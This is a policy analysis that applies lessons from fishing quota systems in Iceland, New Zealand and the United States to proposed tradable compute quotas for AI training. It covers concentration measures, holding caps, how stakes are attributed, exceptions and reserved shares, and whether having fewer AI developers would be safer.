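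Renting would make consolidation of ownership less likely, because a small holder could earn money from quota without selling it. Control could still gather with whoever rents the most, and a limit on ownership alone, like New Zealand's, would miss this. Renting can also widen access. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* sets out the research rules preferred under Plan A, which would let anyone buy computing time in the data centres where companies train their models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

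Cross-ownership would mostly make consolidation harder to see, as it has in Iceland. The cloud companies' minority stakes in AI labs also give them a reason to favour those labs when quota is short, which makes consolidation somewhat more likely.

### A training run needs a minimum amount of quota

A boat with half as much quota can still catch half as many fish, but a lab with half the compute needed for a frontier training run can't train a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable in the world.

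Suppose the cap is 100 units a year, a frontier run needs 20, and ten holders have 10 each. The HHI is 10 × 10² = 1,000, and nobody can train a frontier model until holders pool their quota. At most five runs fit under the cap. If five holders buy out the other five, the HHI becomes

5 × 20² = 2,000

Concentration doubled even though no holder could influence prices. A 12% holding cap would limit each holder to 12 units, which would rule out every frontier run unless the law let holders combine quota, for example through joint runs.

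| How holders combine quota | Frontier runs a year | HHI of ownership | Possible under a 12% cap on ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 0 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Five holders buy out the other five | 5 | 2,000 | No |
| Pairs take turns renting each other's quota | 5 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Pairs train one model together | 5 | 1,000 | Yes, if the law counts partners separately |
| Each holder saves one year's quota for the next | 5 on average | 1,000 | Yes |

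The size of a training run makes consolidation of ownership much more likely only where holders can't rent, share or save their rights. Competitors might refuse to take turns, since the company that went first could use its new model to win the other's customers. Saving creates a problem for the regulator, because ten holders who all saved for a year could together use 200 units in the next.

Partners wouldn't need to put their chips in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a run on 100,000 H100s spread across 20 data centres, with an illustrative 30% increase in cost. If all of that increase were extra compute, the run in the example would need 26 units, and only three such runs would fit under the cap.

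The example exaggerates today's problem because its training run uses a fifth of all quota. According to Epoch AI, a lab with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at once. Newer runs are larger, but the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 also went to experiments rather than final training runs. Run size would matter more under a very tight cap, or if quota covered only frontier training, as Christoph proposes.

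It would also matter more if runs grew faster than the cap. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year and the cap fourfold, a run that used 20% of the cap would use 28% three years later, and only three such runs would fit instead of five.

### Buying quota so that a rival can't

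Shutting out a competitor is rarely profitable in fishing, because each company's cod competes with fish from many countries. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they sell similar products to the same customers. If one of them can't train its next model, some of its customers will move to the others. Misiolek and Elder's model of exclusion therefore fits AI better than fishing, which makes consolidation of compute rights more likely.

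Suppose a block of quota earns a small lab $2 billion a year. A larger lab with plenty of compute would earn only $1 billion a year by using it, but would gain another $1.5 billion from customers that the small lab could no longer serve. The larger lab can bid up to $2.5 billion a year and win the quota, even though it would make worse use of it. A fishing company that would earn $1 billion a year from using a quota, and gain nothing from its rival's departure, would stop bidding at $1 billion.

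Shutting a lab out takes less quota when a training run has a minimum size. In the 100-unit example, a lab with 19 units can't train a frontier model, so a competitor can exclude it by keeping it from getting one more. New Zealand's gurnard skipper is in a similar position when the elephant fish entitlement runs out. A company with 81 units would be the only possible frontier developer, because the others would have only 19 units even if they pooled their quota.

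Publishing AI research could strengthen companies' motive to buy up compute quota. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes better algorithms as AI companies' main protection against competitors and recommends making almost all of them public. If every company had the same algorithms, acquiring more quota would be one of the few remaining ways to stay ahead.

A general compute quota would be hard to corner, though, because Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers use less than half of the world's compute. A lab whose rivals were buying up quota could still get some from cloud companies or from firms that use chips to recommend videos. It would have fewer sources if the quota covered only frontier training.

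### Ageing chips and better algorithms

A lead in chips fades unless the owner keeps spending. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so after three years the same money buys 1.3³, or about 2.2 times, as much computing power. The world's stock also tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the chips sold by the end of that year were less than a year old. Consolidation is therefore less likely than in a market for a lasting asset, but only if holders must earn quota again as chips age. An authority that issued permanent quota based on who owned chips on one date would preserve a lead that might otherwise have disappeared. Iceland did something similar when it based lasting shares on catches from the early 1980s.

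Better algorithms let each unit of quota do more. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that algorithmic progress was equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, the 20-unit run would need only 10 units nine months later, and each of the ten holders could do it alone. After three years, one unit would do what 16 do today. More holders could then reach a given level of capability, which would reduce the pressure to pool quota.

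The gap between the leading developers and the rest could remain. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues expect a small number of developers to build the most capable models for as long as extra compute keeps improving them. A company with better private algorithms would also have a reason to buy compute rights. If it gets twice as much from each unit, it can pay about twice as much for it, and it would buy out less efficient companies much as productive boats took over the catch of weaker ones. Publishing the algorithms would weaken this motive but strengthen the motive to shut rivals out.

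A regulator who wanted to limit what AI systems can do would have to tighten the rules as algorithms improved. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let its monitoring body adjust the limits on training for this reason. If the regulator in the example cut the cap to 50 units when the compute needed for a run fell to 10, each holder would have 5 and would again need a partner.

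### A concentrated start, with governments as holders

Five American companies already own 71% of AI compute, whereas Iceland's ten largest fishing companies started with 24% of the quota. Compute therefore has less room to consolidate further, but a quota based on present holdings would give those five companies a legal right to the share they already have. If Hahn's model applies, trade would only partly undo this concentration.

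A government that regards compute as a matter of national security might refuse to sell its compute rights at any price. That would make consolidation between states much less likely, but it would also make the first division close to permanent, so governments would fight harder over it. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that China and the United States would struggle most over the robot cap, since a limit per person would reduce China's lead and the United States would object to a limit based on existing numbers. They would probably swap sides on compute, because the United States has the lead there.

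*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also gives the United States a large lead, with about 75% of AI computing capacity to China's 15% and the European Union's 5%. China's figure is about three times Epoch AI's, but the HHI by country is only slightly higher, at 5,875 or more.

If the ten holders in the example were states and none would sell or share quota, nobody could train a frontier model. Some governments would welcome that. Others might form partnerships, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a group of mid-sized states could build frontier models together.

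Fixed national shares wouldn't stop consolidation within each country. In Plan A, companies trade permits under a national cap, so one company could end up with an entire country's permits without changing any international figure. New Zealand's species-wide statistics can hide local monopolies in the same way.

### Would fewer holders be safer?

Fishing quotas ended the race to catch fish, but compute quotas might not end a race to build AI. A compute quota would guarantee a company its computing power, but not its customers or its lead over a rival, so developers could keep racing with whatever compute they had. Some researchers think having fewer developers would be a better way to slow them down.

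*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) presents the strongest version of this case. Many AI developers want, or claim to want, to move more slowly and spend much more on safety, but they fear that competitors would overtake them. A single global project would have no such competitors. It could choose its own balance between progress and safety, and the governments behind it could restrict it further. But it could also become very powerful compared with any one of those governments.

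*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. It also warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent. With n developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 5% for one, 23% for five and 40% for ten. Developers who see the same evidence would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase would be smaller.

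Fewer developers might also be easier to inspect. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, and Heim and colleagues think governments can use compute to govern the few developers at the frontier. (They note that several of them work at OpenAI and invite readers to be suspicious.) But the inspectors' workload depends heavily on how small a run they must watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its monitoring threshold at 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. At that level, inspectors would have to watch many small operators even if a single company held all the quota for large runs.

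Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western work towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), makes the fullest case against a single developer. The merger would remove the competitors best able to notice and expose wrongdoing. People elsewhere would have less access to advanced AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better products to more people for less money. The project would also work more closely with the American government, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Its leaders could abandon any formal checks on their power more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

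Forethought also doubts that a merger would slow the race much, since China might respond by speeding up, and rival companies sometimes compete to be safer. It considers the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively judges that centralising would do more harm than good.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that even if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) stayed under human control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Power today is more dispersed than compute. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. The United States has about three-quarters of AI compute, and Google alone has about a quarter. If power came to depend mainly on compute, it would probably be far more concentrated than wealth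 is now.

Supporters of a merger recognise some of these drawbacks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led project with allies that might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. If the four were equal in size, the HHI would rise from 2,500 to 10,000. The paper acknowledges that the project would be more bureaucratic than the market, leave companies less room to experiment and encourage everyone to train models the same way.

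Plan A tries to slow the race without reducing the number of developers. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, argues for similarly capable companies in many countries. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, so any advantage from a new algorithm would quickly disappear. Kokotajlo admits that this may not be enough, since a few chief executives and presidents could still act together. He and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt the plan, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

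The safety case for having few developers is much weaker if governments can inspect each other's data centres and make companies share their research than if they can't agree on inspection. Ownership limits are easier to loosen than to tighten, which is some reason to start with many holders anyway, but a race among many developers could also cause irreversible harm.

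## How could limits on compute quota be written so that they bind?

Since 2007, American law has required a limit on concentration in every new tradable fishing quota system. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, the regional councils that design these systems must stop any holder from acquiring an "excessive share" by setting a maximum percentage that one holder may "hold, acquire, or use". Congress let the councils choose the percentage and decide whose quota counts towards it. A compute authority would face the same choices, and a 12% cap could be strict or meaningless depending on whose quota it counted.

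### What the cap counts

The glossary in the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems' *Fair Shares* (2026), a study of American quota systems, defines an excessive-share cap as a limit on how much quota share one entity may hold. The statute's phrase "acquire, or use" is broader because it also covers the annual entitlement, which New Zealand left uncapped in 2001.

The surfclam and ocean quahog fishery off the eastern United States has separate caps on long-term quota and on each year's entitlement, which is issued as tags, one for every 32-bushel cage of clams. Under the National Marine Fisheries Service's final rule (2022), one owner may hold up to 35% of the long-term quota for surfclams and up to 65% of a year's tags. For ocean quahogs, the limits are 40% of the quota and 70% of the tags. The tag caps are higher because a few factories process most of the clams, and they lease tags from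 many owners to pass on to the boats that supply them.

The agency adds up all the tags a company gets during the year, without subtracting those it uses or passes on. A company that starts with 100 tags, acquires 200, gives away 50 and then acquires 50 more counts as having had 350. Otherwise a company could use its tags in spring, get more in summer and never exceed the limit on any one day.

A lab can buy lasting quota, buy one year's entitlement, or rent chips from a cloud company whose own quota covers the work. Renting transfers no quota, so it would not appear in a register of quota trades. Anthropic's deal for xAI's data centres, for example, covered about 1.5% of the AI chips that existed at the end of 2025. A cap on use would have to count rented compute towards the company that decides what the chips do. The records for this mostly exist, since cloud providers already track use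 by the chip-hour, as Christoph points out. But they show only which account used the chips, and one company can open several accounts.

The American way of counting tags would not suit cloud companies. A company that bought 1% of the year's entitlement each month and resold it to customers would be counted as holding 12% by December, even if it ran no models itself. An authority could instead count entitlement towards whoever runs the work. Unused entitlement would still have to count towards the company holding it, because otherwise a company could buy it just to keep it from rivals.

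If quota covered only large training runs, developers could split their work into pieces below the threshold. Christoph raises this problem for any permit system. A company that trained a model in four stages, each just under the threshold, would need no quota, and none of that compute would count towards its cap. The authority could prevent this by adding up all the compute used to train each model.

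### How high to set it

American councils have chosen very different levels. An appendix to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Atlantic Surfclam and Ocean Quahog Excessive Shares Amendment* (2019) lists the caps in other fisheries at that time:

| Fishery | Most that one holder may have |
|---|---|
| Alaska halibut and sablefish | 0.5–1.5%, depending on species and area |
| Atlantic scallops | 5% of quota share |
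| Red snapper | 6% |
| Bering Sea pollock | 17.5% of the catch, 30% of processing |
| Bering Sea crab | 1–20%, depending on the fishery |
| Golden tilefish | 49% |

The level of a cap depends on what the council wants to prevent. Alaska's low caps were meant to preserve a fleet of many working owners. The Mid-Atlantic council was mainly worried that one company might gain power over prices, and it got advice from the consulting firm Compass Lexecon in 2011.

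Lopez (2011), in *CIE Independent Review of the Technical Report on Recommendations for Excessive-Share Limits*, describes the consultants' method. They worked out who controlled the quota and which other clams competed with the fishery's own, such as imports. Then they tried out different caps, assumed that every large holder had grown to the cap, and calculated the HHI. A cap passed if the HHI stayed at or below 2,500, then the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, and if at least three efficient processors could survive. Their calculation amounts to

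HHI = 10,000 × c × (1 − f) / (1 + o)²

c is the cap, f is the share of quota held by small firms, and o is the outside supply as a fraction of the fishery's quota. The formula is exact when the large holders' combined share is a whole multiple of the cap, and slightly too high otherwise. With no small firms and no outside supply, a 20% cap gives 2,000. Outside supply equal to 10% of the quota lowers that to 1,653.

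Lopez put the small firms' share at about 10% and net imports at 20–25%. With f = 0.1 and o = 0.2, a 40% cap gives exactly 2,500. The consultants recommended a cap of 30–40%, or a two-part cap of 30% on long-term holdings and 40–60% on short-term ones. They set the long-term cap lower because a company that controls quota for many seasons can plan to keep rivals out.

The threshold has since fallen to 1,800, so the same method would now allow a surfclam cap of about 29%, less than the 35% the council adopted. Under a worldwide compute cap there would be no outside supply. If small holders had 21% of the quota, roughly their share of chips at the end of 2025, the highest cap that would pass is 0.18 / 0.79, or about 23%. Google would start slightly above that. A 12% cap would be much stricter, since Microsoft and Amazon would also start above it.

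But a method designed to keep prices competitive may be the wrong one for compute. The consultants first asked whether a fishery needed a cap on quota holdings at all. A monopolist raises prices by selling less. If the government's catch limit is already below what a monopolist would choose to sell, leaving quota unused would only lose money, so by this reasoning no holding cap is needed. A limit on total compute adopted for safety might well be that tight. By the same test, no holding cap would be needed even if one lab were buying quota to stop its rivals from training, because that lab could use everything it bought and still shut the others out.

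*Summary of Findings by the Center for Independent Experts* (Walden 2011) reports that all three outside reviewers of the study wanted more attention to the power of buyers. Boats can sell their clams to only a few factories, while the factories sell to a large market with many substitutes. Small AI labs are in a similar position to the boats because they depend on a few cloud companies for chips and often for customers. A regulator that watched only the price of AI services could overlook this dependence.

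The reviewers disagreed about the cap. Lopez thought that 30–40% might be too strict and that two-thirds could be better if large factories were much cheaper to run. Ani Katchova of the University of Kentucky treated the range as a general guideline and perhaps a lower bound. Ragnar Arnason of the University of Iceland thought the data were too limited to justify any cap. Some industry representatives later asked for a cap of 95%.

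The reviewers did agree that quota prices should be more open. If much of the quota goes unused and its owners compete, a year's entitlement should cost almost nothing, since owners would rather sell it cheaply than waste it. In 2016–17 boats landed only 67% of the surfclam quota and 58% of the ocean quahog quota, and processors said tags cost close to nothing once a surplus was clear. A high price alongside unused quota would suggest that someone was holding it back, but a low price is weaker evidence of competition, because a few powerful buyers could also have pushed it down. A compute authority could compare prices with unused quota every month if it required traders to report prices.

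The authority would also have to revisit the level of the cap. The clam caps come up for review at least every ten years, which would be far too slow for compute.

### Whose quota counts

Iceland mostly ignores minority stakes, while the American clam rule counts every stake as if it were full ownership. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States* (2022), the proposed rule, illustrates this with an invented family business. Sue holds 2% of the quota and part-owns ABC Clams, which holds 5%, so she counts as controlling 7%. Mary, the other owner, holds no quota herself, but her brother holds 4%, so she counts as controlling 9%. ABC Clams counts as controlling 11%, because the agency adds Sue's 2% and the brother's 4% to the company's own 5%.

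How stakes are counted can matter more than the cap itself. The Mid-Atlantic council measured the largest surfclam holding in 2016–17, including leased tags, in several ways. The holding was 28% when each owner counted only a proportion of a company's quota, but 49% when every stake counted in full, companies with a shared officer counted together, and tags that an owner had passed on still counted. A 40% cap would have allowed the holding under the first method and required the holder to reduce it under the second.

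Suppose an authority caps each company's compute quota at 12% of the total. A cloud company holds 11% and rents another 5% as annual entitlement. It also owns 27% of a lab that holds 8% of the quota, and 14% of another lab that holds 6%. These stakes are about the size of Microsoft's in OpenAI in 2025 and Amazon's in Anthropic.

| Stakes that count | Lasting quota | With the rented 5% |
|---|---|---|
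| Majority stakes, in full | 11% | 16% |
| Stakes of 20% or more, in proportion | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| All stakes, in proportion | 14% | 19% |
| Stakes of 20% or more, in full | 19% | 24% |
| Stakes of 10% or more, in full | 25% | 30% |

Under a majority test like Iceland's, the company is within the cap and could buy another 1%. Under a 10% threshold, it holds more than twice the limit. If the cap also covers annual entitlement, so that rented quota counts, the company exceeds it under every attribution rule in the table, even a weak one.

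Companies would adjust their stakes to fit the rule. If a stake counted in full once it reached 20%, the cloud company could sell about 7% of the first lab's shares, keep 19.9%, and cut its total from 19% to 11%. Counting stakes in proportion removes the advantage of stopping just below a threshold. To reach 12% by selling shares in that lab, the company would have to cut its stake from 27% to 2%, so it would probably sell two points of quota instead. Proportional counting can understate influence, though, because a 27% holder with seats on the board may get its way on everything that matters.

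The clam rule treats anyone who owns part of a company as holding all of its quota, which would work badly for listed companies. The clam fishery had only 64 recorded owners of surfclam quota in 2019, many of them small businesses. Cloud companies have millions of shareholders, including investment funds that own a little of each company. A fund with 1% of every large cloud company would count as controlling all their quota. The clam rule also stops a company from acquiring more quota if any of its shareholders is over the cap, so a single fund could block all of these companies from buying. A compute rule would need to exempt small passive stakes.

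It would also have to count more than voting shares, since Amazon and Google have none in Anthropic. Long contracts can give control without any stake. Lopez warned that, under the consultants' definition, a factory could process two-thirds of the clams while officially controlling a third of the quota and owning none. A cloud company with an exclusive ten-year contract to supply a lab might be in a similar position. The fisheries service used to ask whether a transfer was part of a long-term contract and who the companies' officers were. The answers could have been useful evidence of control, but the service stopped asking because the clam caps don't use that information.

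### Who may grant exceptions

New Zealand lets a minister approve holdings above the cap, and companies have cited earlier approvals to argue for their own. The American clam rule gives officials much less discretion. They can reject any trade that would take a buyer over the cap, and the buyer can't appeal within the agency. A company that goes over the cap by accident, for example through a change of ownership, has to correct the excess. The rule also prohibits any action to evade a cap.

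It does make an exception for lenders. If a bank holds quota as security for a loan, the quota counts towards the borrower's limit. That makes sense for a bank, but a compute authority would have to restrict the exception to lenders with no AI business. Otherwise a cloud company could lend money to a lab, take the lab's quota as security and have none of it count towards its own limit.

Governments would probably want wider exceptions for compute, because one that sees AI as a matter of national security might want one of its own companies to be very large. In a system shared between countries, that government shouldn't be able to approve the exception alone. The other members could vote on it, and each approval could expire after a few years unless they renewed it. A limit on the combined size of all exceptions would also help, because without one, three companies with permission to hold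 25% each could own three-quarters of the quota despite a 12% cap.

The procedure for changing a cap can bias it upwards. The Mid-Atlantic council's 2019 draft included a quicker way to adjust the percentage, but only when the change wouldn't make anyone sell. The quicker procedure would therefore mostly have been used to raise the cap, a pattern similar to the ratchet that Byrne saw in Iceland. A compute authority could avoid this bias by using the same procedure to raise and lower the cap.

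### Setting the cap before trading starts

Owners of American clam quota traded it for 32 years before there was a cap on how much anyone could hold. A general standard in federal fisheries law already prohibited excessive shares when the system began in 1990, but the council relied on antitrust law to enforce it. The fisheries service was supposed to watch the trades and alert the Justice Department if quota became too concentrated. The service could not do this, because owners set up new companies to hold quota and it had no way to find out who was behind them. While drafting the cap, council and agency staff asked the Justice Department what part it might play, and learned that its review procedure for planned deals had mostly been used for much larger ones.

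In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the council define an excessive share. The 2011 study and its reviewers found that managers first needed better records of who owned and leased quota. The service began collecting those records in 2016, the council chose its caps in December 2019, and the caps took effect on 23 December 2022. By then the council did not want to force anyone to sell, so it set both caps above the largest existing holdings. The only public comments came from three representatives of the surfclam industry, who all supported the rule.

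A compute authority could avoid much of this delay by registering the people and companies behind each holder before it issued any quota. It could then apply the cap to the first allocation. With a 12% cap and shares based on chips owned at the end of 2025, Google would be 13 percentage points over, Microsoft 5.5 and Amazon 0.5, so the authority would have 19% of all quota left to auction or reserve. If it let the three companies keep the excess, as Alaska and New Zealand did with their first recipients, that 19% would stay with the companies until they chose to sell.

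Holding those companies to 12% need not leave their chips idle. They could rent the machines to customers who had their own quota, much as a boat owner can fish under someone else's quota. They would probably resist the cap because they would lose the power to decide who used the machines.

An early cap will still need changing, and the law can make this easier. Under the American statute, quota issued in systems created since 2007 is a permit lasting up to ten years. The government renews the permit unless it has been revoked or changed, and owes the holder no compensation in either case. The government must also provide for revoking the quota of anyone found to have broken the antitrust laws. If compute quota were sold on such terms, buyers would have warning that the cap might fall and would presumably pay less, though anyone who paid full price anyway would still bear the loss.

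### Making the holder do the training

A limit on how much quota an owner can hold does not stop the owner from leasing it out and living on the rent, which is why Alaska added its owner-operator rule. A similar rule for compute could require quota holders to carry out their own training runs and forbid them to lease their quota to others.

Inspectors can easily check whether a quota owner is on a boat, but a company that holds compute quota can't be physically present at a training run. Inspectors would instead have to check who designed the run, who paid for it and who kept the finished model. Without these checks, a holder could hire a lab to do all the work, let the lab keep the model in return for a fee, and call the run its own, much like the Alaskan owners who bought a stake in a boat for a single trip. The check on who keeps the model is probably the hardest to evade, because the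 model is what the lab wants.

The rule's effect would depend heavily on whether it banned renting chips or only renting quota. If the authority gave quota to chip owners and required them to do their own training, Amazon and Google could keep training. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of their strongest competitors, mostly rent chips and would have to build data centres or stop training. Universities and start-ups that rent by the hour would be shut out as well.

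Giving quota to the companies that train models would avoid this, as long as they could still rent machines. Alaska's rule is similar in that a quota owner has to be on board but doesn't need to own the boat.

Even a ban on renting quota alone would hurt small firms, because it would force them to buy a lasting right for a temporary need. Suppose a start-up needs entitlement worth $50 million for one training run. If investors expect a 10% return, a quota share that provides this much entitlement every year would cost about $500 million. The start-up could sell the share after the run, but it would first have to raise the $500 million and bear the risk of a fall in price. A large company that trains all year would not have this problem, so the ban would favour the firms it was meant to restrain.

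One compromise would let holders return entitlement they don't need to the authority, which would auction it for that year. Small firms could then get quota for a single run, and no holder could choose who uses its spare quota or tie them to its cloud services. Holders would still earn something if the authority passed on part of the auction price. But the authority would have to run frequent auctions, and it would still need the cap on annual use to stop a few large companies from buying everything on offer.

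An owner-operator rule also has to address anyone already renting out quota when it takes effect. McIlwain's case study for the Environmental Defense Fund, *Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program* (2013), credited Alaska's rules with encouraging owner-operators, but the exemption for initial recipients had grown, though it was supposed to shrink. Companies don't retire, so an exemption for the first holders of compute quota might never end. It would need a fixed end date and should cover only the quota issued at the start.

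### Small lots, closed classes and reserved shares

The authority could also issue some quota in small lots that nobody may divide or merge, and limit how many lots one company can own. Alaska's blocks of fishing quota sold at a discount, but new owners still entered more slowly as quota prices rose. Small lots of compute would suit university projects and young companies running small experiments. They would be of little use for frontier training unless holders could pool them.

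Another option is a class of quota that large companies may not buy. Iceland's small-boat quota became concentrated despite such a restriction, so a closed class of compute quota would need its own low cap on holdings. It would also need a strong attribution rule to stop a cloud company from buying through a small subsidiary or financing a start-up that agreed to buy on its behalf.

A lab that outgrew the size limit would have to either sell its quota just when it needed more or keep it, leaving less for small firms. The authority could give growing companies a few years to replace their holdings with quota from the open market, which would probably cost more per unit.

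Regulators can reserve shares for groups that couldn't buy them in a market. American law requires fishery councils to help newcomers, small owner-operators, crews and fishing communities where appropriate, including by reserving quota for them. Every federal quota system in the Bering Sea and around the Aleutian Islands must allot a share to 65 communities in western Alaska. According to McIlwain, six regional organisations hold this quota for the communities. The organisations can't sell it, but they can hire fishermen to catch the fish. Consolidation therefore can't take away the communities' long-term right to the quota, and a community without boats still earns money from it.

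A compute authority could reserve quota for public research in the same way. If it set aside 5% of a cap equal to the world's chips at the end of 2025, researchers would have the right to use about a million H100-equivalents, roughly what Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI lab was using that December. They would still have to pay for the machines. The authority could require large cloud companies to host public research at a fixed price as a condition of holding quota, or it could spend auction money on chips.

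Poorer states could also receive quota that they cannot sell, instead of the auction money that Christoph would give them. A state could then offer a developer a year's entitlement in return for a data centre or cheap access to models. But without a cap on annual use, poorer states could rent all their quota to the largest American companies, which would spread the income more widely while leaving the use of compute as concentrated as before.

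Reserved quota is also worth very little when there is more quota than anyone needs. In the clam fishery, large companies can meet their needs from their own tags when there is a surplus, so small owners have nobody to lease to. The Mid-Atlantic council considered dividing the quota into A shares, equal to recent landings, and B shares, which nobody could use until the A shares had run out, but the final rule did not include this. A compute authority could similarly protect small holders and holders of reserved quota while the overall cap was loose, by releasing part of each year's entitlement only once companies had used the rest.
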